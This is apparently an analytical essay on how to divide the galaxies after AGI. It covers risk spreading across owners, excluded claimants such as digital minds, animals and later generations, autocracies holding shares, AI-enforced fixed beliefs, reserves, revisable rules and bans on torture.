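Suppose no owner wastes anything, but there is a 30% chance that the rule ruins every share. For example, the rule might let owners treat digital minds as equipment, and the suffering of those minds might cancel out everything good. All the shares then succeed or fail together, so adding owners does not change that 30% chance.

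| Equal owners | Expected loss | Standard deviation if owners fail independently | Standard deviation if the rule is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 46 points | 46 points |
| 10 | 30% | 14 points | 46 points |
| 100 | 30% | 4.6 points | 46 points |
| 10,000 | 30% | 0.5 points | 46 points |

Even when the risk is misuse, a narrower spread of outcomes isn't better by everyone's standards. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls a future mostly great if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one, and near-best if it achieves at least 90%. A single owner has a 70% chance of reaching both levels. A hundred independent owners are almost certain to produce a mostly great future, but their chance of a near-best one is about one in 640,000. Someone with linear values would be indifferent between the two, because both achieve 70% of the best feasible value on average.

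Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that having several owners might also raise the average, because even two political systems would allow comparison, healthy competition and moral trade. That is plausible, but the gain would come from owners learning from each other and trading, so neighbours who never communicated would get none of it.

Real divisions would also spread the risk less evenly than 100 equal shares. If the monastery, the city and the federation each held a third of the galaxies, the standard deviation would be 26 points. If shares were equal per person, the federation would hold 99%, and if it decided as one body, the standard deviation would be 45 points, almost the same as for a single owner. Failures can also have common causes, as with a design flaw shared by every nightwatchman. If all 100 owners relied on similar AI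 advisers, and their failures therefore had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation would be 21 points, and adding more owners could not bring it below 20.

### Minds that the rule leaves out

Nobody knows whether digital minds will be conscious, so a rule could go wrong either by including them or by excluding them. Suppose there are ten digital minds for every human. An equal split would give humans 9% of the resources, and if the digital minds feel nothing, the other 91% would go to owners who cannot benefit from it. If the rule excludes the digital minds and they do have experiences, ten out of every eleven rightful claimants get nothing. The computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that protecting the welfare of AIs may depend on a good understanding of consciousness. He thinks at least one such problem will probably remain unsolved unless people pause AI development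 for a long time, perhaps decades.

There may be a reason to give AIs property whether or not they are conscious. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect human-level AI systems to pursue goals that humans don't want, and the resulting competition could lead to catastrophic violence. They argue that existing law makes this danger worse, and they propose AI rights as a way to make humans safer. An AI that owned a galaxy would have something to lose in a war, unlike one that received nothing in the division. But this reason applies only to AIs powerful enough to be a threat, so it doesn't support giving a share to weaker digital minds or to animals.

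Animals are a less puzzling case because few people doubt that a pig can suffer. A pig has no use for a galaxy, and although a trustee could hold resources for it, it would benefit far more from limits on what owners may do to it. Today's law treats farm animals as property, and if the common rules don't cover animals, that treatment could spread to every settled star system. If a single community built factory farms, it would be misusing its share, but other communities might treat their animals better. If the common rules defined torture as something only a person can suffer, animals would have no protection in any community.

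Later generations are the largest group that a rule could leave out. If the rule divides resources among the people counted in a fixed census and lets them pass on their shares, later generations have a claim through their ancestors, but people whom an owner creates without making them heirs get nothing. An owner could, for example, fill a galaxy with people who have no legal claim to the stars they live around.

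### Shares in the wrong unit

A rule can include everyone and still measure their shares badly. Suppose it gives each community stars with the same total brightness. A small red dwarf can be a thousand times dimmer than the Sun but shine for hundreds of times as long. It may release a large fraction of the Sun's lifetime energy output, yet it would count under the rule as a thousandth of a Sun. A community that received bright, short-lived stars would run out of energy long before its neighbours.

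If the division rule undervalues red dwarfs, bidders in an auction with equal budgets could correct the mistake by bidding more for them. But markets are much worse at correcting errors about who counts. If the rule ignores digital minds, they have no tokens to bid with, so the price of a galaxy will not reflect what it would be worth to them.

### A ruler's claim and a people's claim

Under a headcount rule, a country of 1.4 billion people, such as China, would get about 17% of the reachable universe, or 3.4 billion galaxies. But the rule doesn't settle who controls that share. If the government does, a ruler can use every citizen's claim. One fear raised in the debate about *AI 2040* was that such a deal could give one dictator power over as many as 10⁵² future people, and that an enforcing AI would guarantee that power. Even if most of those people had lives worth living, they would be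 at the mercy of someone they had not chosen.

Totalitarian states killed over 100 million people in the 20th century. *Stable totalitarianism* observes that such states have typically fallen through war, resistance or a failed succession. An enforcing AI would protect a dictator from foreign armies. The dictator's own AI systems could detect resistance early, and a ruler who did not age would need no successor. So an autocracy with a guaranteed share might last far longer than any has on Earth.

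Still, refusing an autocracy any share might provoke it to fight for everything. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. If they compete for dominance, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser one. Under logarithmic utility, an even chance of winning is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each side 5,000. Each should prefer the equal split unless it is more than about 92% likely to win.

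A deal need not increase the share an autocracy can expect to control. If it has a 50% chance of winning everything, a guaranteed half leaves its expected share unchanged and removes the risk that it rules the whole universe. But if its chance of winning is only 10%, an equal split raises its expected share fivefold. Someone who cares mainly about limiting autocratic rule should therefore offer it a share no larger than its chance of winning. It may still accept, because under logarithmic utility a state with a 10% chance should take any guaranteed share above about 2.5 units, a tiny fraction of the stock. In practice it would probably hold out for much more, since the other side also wants to avoid a conflict.

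If individual citizens held the shares instead, a dictator would lose resources whenever someone left. The dictator would then have a reason to treat people well, but also to raise children who could not imagine leaving. The enforcing AI could remove border guards more easily than it could judge whether an education had this effect. Leaving would also be far harder for people born in a distant galaxy, where the nearest alternative might be millions of years' travel away.

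Giving shares to individuals would also let billions of people become small autocrats. A person with 2.4 galaxies could found settlements around more than a hundred billion stars and write the laws for all of them. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of neglected problems in AI safety, includes the danger that AI-granted power over space colonies will corrupt people's values, or reveal what those values already were. The rule could limit this danger by transferring political control of each settlement from its founder to its adult residents. Founders who wanted a monastery to remain one forever would object, and this would be a serious loss for strict communities. But without such a limit, the rule would treat a founder's claim as the residents' claim, the same mistake that gives a dictator a nation's share.

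### Beliefs that an AI keeps in place

Communities could also use AI to stop their members from changing their minds. UmamiCuboid, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. The commenter counted the quarter of humanity that is Muslim among them, which is unfair, because belonging to a religion is weak evidence of wanting to make one's beliefs unchangeable. But the worry doesn't depend on any one religion and applies equally to political movements.

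Another commenter replied that the settlers' original culture would matter little after trillions of years of cultural change, and doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep their beliefs for more than a couple of thousand years. In the same AI Futures Project discussion, Dai asked what would stop people from telling their AIs to keep them faithful to a creed. The commenter thought few people would both plan for superintelligence and want their orthodoxy never to evolve. Dai answered that this would take no planning, and that among billions of believers, someone would try it and others would copy them or compete to look more devout.

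Dai's answer is more convincing, because AI could remove the drift the other commenter relied on. Suppose a community has a 50% chance of abandoning its creed in any 1,000 years. After 10,000 years, only about one community in a thousand would still have its original creed. If an AI reduced the chance of abandonment to one in a million per 1,000 years, 99.9% of communities would still have their original creed after a million years.

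Even if few people chose to fix their beliefs permanently at first, most could eventually do so. If 1% of the communities still open to change fixed their beliefs every 1,000 years, 63% would have done so after 100,000 years and more than 99% after 500,000. The communities might fix different beliefs, so the future could remain diverse, but hardly anyone would still be able to discover a mistake.

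The commenter suggested a global rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. The rule would protect some adults but would be harder to apply to children, because parents could have an AI tutor steer a child away from doubt without ever asking the child to commit to anything. UmamiCuboid added that fundamentalists often encourage each other to avoid situations that might test their faith, so they would be unlikely to seek the information the rule required.

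### Whether to live and let live

The case for tolerating such communities is that without an agreement to live and let live in space, people would probably struggle to control what everyone believes, and the winner might have worse values than the average community. People used to fight wars over religion, and each side believed that its opponents' victory would be terrible. The commenter argued that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other deals people have tried.

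UmamiCuboid was not persuaded, and pointed to the withdrawal of American forces from Afghanistan, which was terrible for the country's women. The example shows that leaving a community alone can be very bad for people inside it. It doesn't show that outsiders would do better by ruling the community, or that they could have succeeded in Afghanistan, where they had already fought for twenty years.

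A seemingly more important difference between religious toleration on Earth and in space is that an enforcing AI could make non-interference permanent, even for communities that nobody would have agreed to tolerate if they had known what those communities would become. On Earth, people in intolerant countries could still hear foreign ideas, and other countries could impose sanctions or take in refugees if things became much worse. Toleration is therefore easier to defend if the common rules also protect a way out and some contact with the outside world.

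### Why not settle the moral questions first

If a superintelligent AI can work out exactly what the bans on torture and slavery in *AI 2040* cover, it could probably solve most other moral problems with a little more time. Someone in the AI Futures Project discussion therefore asked why the negotiators don't ask it what the best civilisation would be like before dividing the galaxies.

The scenario author who would mostly leave such questions to AIs conceded in reply that AIs might not become good at philosophy by default, and said he wished he had thought and written about this more carefully. In the scenario, people spend many years working with AIs of roughly human ability, and he hopes they will use that time to make the AIs better at philosophy.

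Good philosophy might still not produce agreement. In a separate discussion, Dai argued that people would first need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning should work, and that its results would have to convince everyone. He also thinks people often adopt moral views to gain status but seldom admit it, which makes the problem hard even to discuss. If each community trained its own AI to reason in ways the community approved of, the AIs might only repeat the original disagreement.

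The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and would act where those wishes agreed. People would not have to ask the AI for the moral truth. Some people object that after a thousand years of thought they might want things that seem alien to them now, and they see no reason to be bound by those wishes. One commenter suggested a milder version, in which the AI would work out what your wiser self would do to help you as you are today, and would act only on conclusions that recurred across many simulations of how your thinking might develop.

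Yudkowsky's version starts by giving every living human equal weight, though the idealised humans could then choose different weights. Some supporters expect the process to reach the same conclusions from one person's wishes as from everyone's, in which case the starting weights would hardly matter. If they are wrong, the weights amount to another division rule, which divides influence instead of galaxies and again leaves animals and digital minds dependent on human sympathy. A process that gives today's humans the final say can correct a mistake about who counts only if those humans would come to care about whoever was left out.

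MacAskill proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a state from which society can steer towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that is. In viatopia, the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views flourish, and people make major decisions thoughtfully while many futures are still possible. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in February 2026, he argued that committing forever to today's best guesses could build in errors that nobody can see yet.

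Delaying expansion for a thousand years of moral inquiry would put only about one part in five million of the reachable universe out of reach, but one community might become more powerful than the others in the meantime and lose its reason to share. The communities could therefore agree early that nobody may seize the galaxies, then divide a small part and decide later how to divide the rest. They would still need to specify who may take part in the inquiry, or those who held the first shares could decide its outcome alone.

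Forethought describes bets on moral questions that could help with the postponed part. Two people might agree that one will pay the other if a future AI model concludes that there are objective moral facts. They would choose the model, the wording of the question and the date in advance, test the model for fairness, and cancel the bet if it reached no conclusion. The communities could similarly reserve galaxies for digital minds and release those galaxies to humans only if an agreed model found that the minds had no experiences. Both sides would argue over which model to use, and digital minds might not be there to take part. Even so, accepting a test before anyone knew its result would be easier than giving up galaxies afterwards.

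### What a reserve can repair

Keeping resources in reserve protects against misuse if people learn from their mistakes. Suppose the communities divide 10% of the stock now and waste 30% of that portion. If they learn nothing and divide the rest the same way, they will waste 30% overall. If they learn enough to waste only 10% of the rest, they will waste 12% overall. A reserve can therefore raise the average outcome, which spreading the stock among more owners cannot do by itself.

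A reserve can also repair errors about who counts, but it may have to be very large. If there are *n* newly recognised claimants for each original one, giving everyone an equal share requires a reserve of *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) of the stock.

| Newly recognised claimants | Reserve needed for equal shares |
|---|---|
| 1 for every 9 original claimants | 10% |
| 1 for every original claimant | 50% |
| 10 for every original claimant | 91% |
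| 1,000 for every original claimant | 99.9% |

These numbers assume that nobody can inflate the count by copying themselves. They also show that holding back a tenth of the stock would do little for digital minds if they came to outnumber humans. Releasing only a tenth at first would leave enough for nine newcomers per original claimant, but later releases would steadily reduce that margin. The release schedule should therefore depend on how much people have learned about consciousness, not only on how many years have passed.

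Forethought suggests a similar limit for private deals, under which nobody could stake more than about 10% of their eventual claim. This would limit how much a foolish seller could lose, but it would not help someone who never received a claim.

### Rules that people can revise

A revisable rule would let the communities correct errors that a reserve can't cover. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. That uncertainty may have made the treaty possible. A first agreement on space could similarly cover only the resources that people could use within about 20 years. But whoever was strongest when a temporary rule came up for review could demand better terms.

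Revisions can also introduce new errors. Suppose the original rule has a 20% chance of being wrong, and each review has a 50% chance of correcting a wrong rule and a 5% chance of spoiling a right one. After one review the chance of a wrong rule falls to 14%, and after many it settles at about 9%. But if a review had more than a 12.5% chance of spoiling a right rule, the communities would do better to keep the original. Owners with a lot to gain from a worse rule could easily push the chance above that level.

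Errors about who deserves a share are particularly hard to correct, because the people who benefit from them usually control the vote. If humans owned everything and discovered that an equal number of digital minds deserved equal shares, each human would have to give up half. The correction would also become harder over time. Once humans had lived around a star for thousands of years, they could argue, as Waldron does about settlers in New Zealand, that circumstances had changed too much for them to return it. So the rule should specify in advance what will happen if people discover new claimants, and give an independent trustee the power to demand a review on the claimants' behalf.

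Forethought would also let an agreed AI model cancel deals that someone had seriously misjudged, given what they could have known at the time, but not deals in which someone had merely been unlucky. The communities could apply the same standard to the division itself, but a power to cancel titles would make every owner less secure. It would be safer to use that power only on resources that nobody had yet settled.

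### What bans on torture and slavery would cover

Bans limit the worst kinds of misuse, which matter more than waste. MacAskill estimates in draft work that suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as happiness. If a misused share produced as much suffering as an equal-sized share produced happiness when used well, misuse of 9% to 20% of the stock would cancel out the good in the rest. In the earlier example, where owners misuse 30%, the future would be worse than an empty universe. A perfectly enforced ban would prevent that suffering, so the 30% would only be wasted and the future would have 70% of its possible value.

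Bans matter more when there are more owners. If 8.2 billion people each held a share and only one in a million wanted to torture someone, that would be about 8,200 people, some of them owning whole galaxies. Forethought considers it statistically inevitable that some star systems will go badly wrong as billions of galaxies drift apart culturally. If defence is easier than attack, their neighbours might be unable to stop them.

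But the ban would do nothing about a community that wasted its galaxies, and UmamiCuboid considers that loss very large too. The ban would also need to be defined carefully. The *AI 2040* supplement on space asks what a negative experience is, and whether the rules should allow suffering that is necessary for a very good life. Too narrow a definition would let owners torture minds in ways its drafters had not imagined, while too broad a definition could outlaw a hard pilgrimage or an ordinary childhood. In a comment on space governance, Aviel Parrack suggests defining catastrophe and tyranny in a way that people could amend later. The definition of torture could work the same way, but it should preferably be harder to weaken than to extend.

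A ban could also repeat the error it was supposed to guard against. If the division rule excludes digital minds, a ban on torturing "persons" probably won't cover them either. The communities could instead protect any mind that has a reasonable chance of being conscious, even before deciding whether it deserves a share. This would take far fewer resources than giving every such mind a galaxy, and it would protect animals as well. It would also apply to the enforcing AI, which might predict what people would do by simulating them in such detail that the simulations could suffer.
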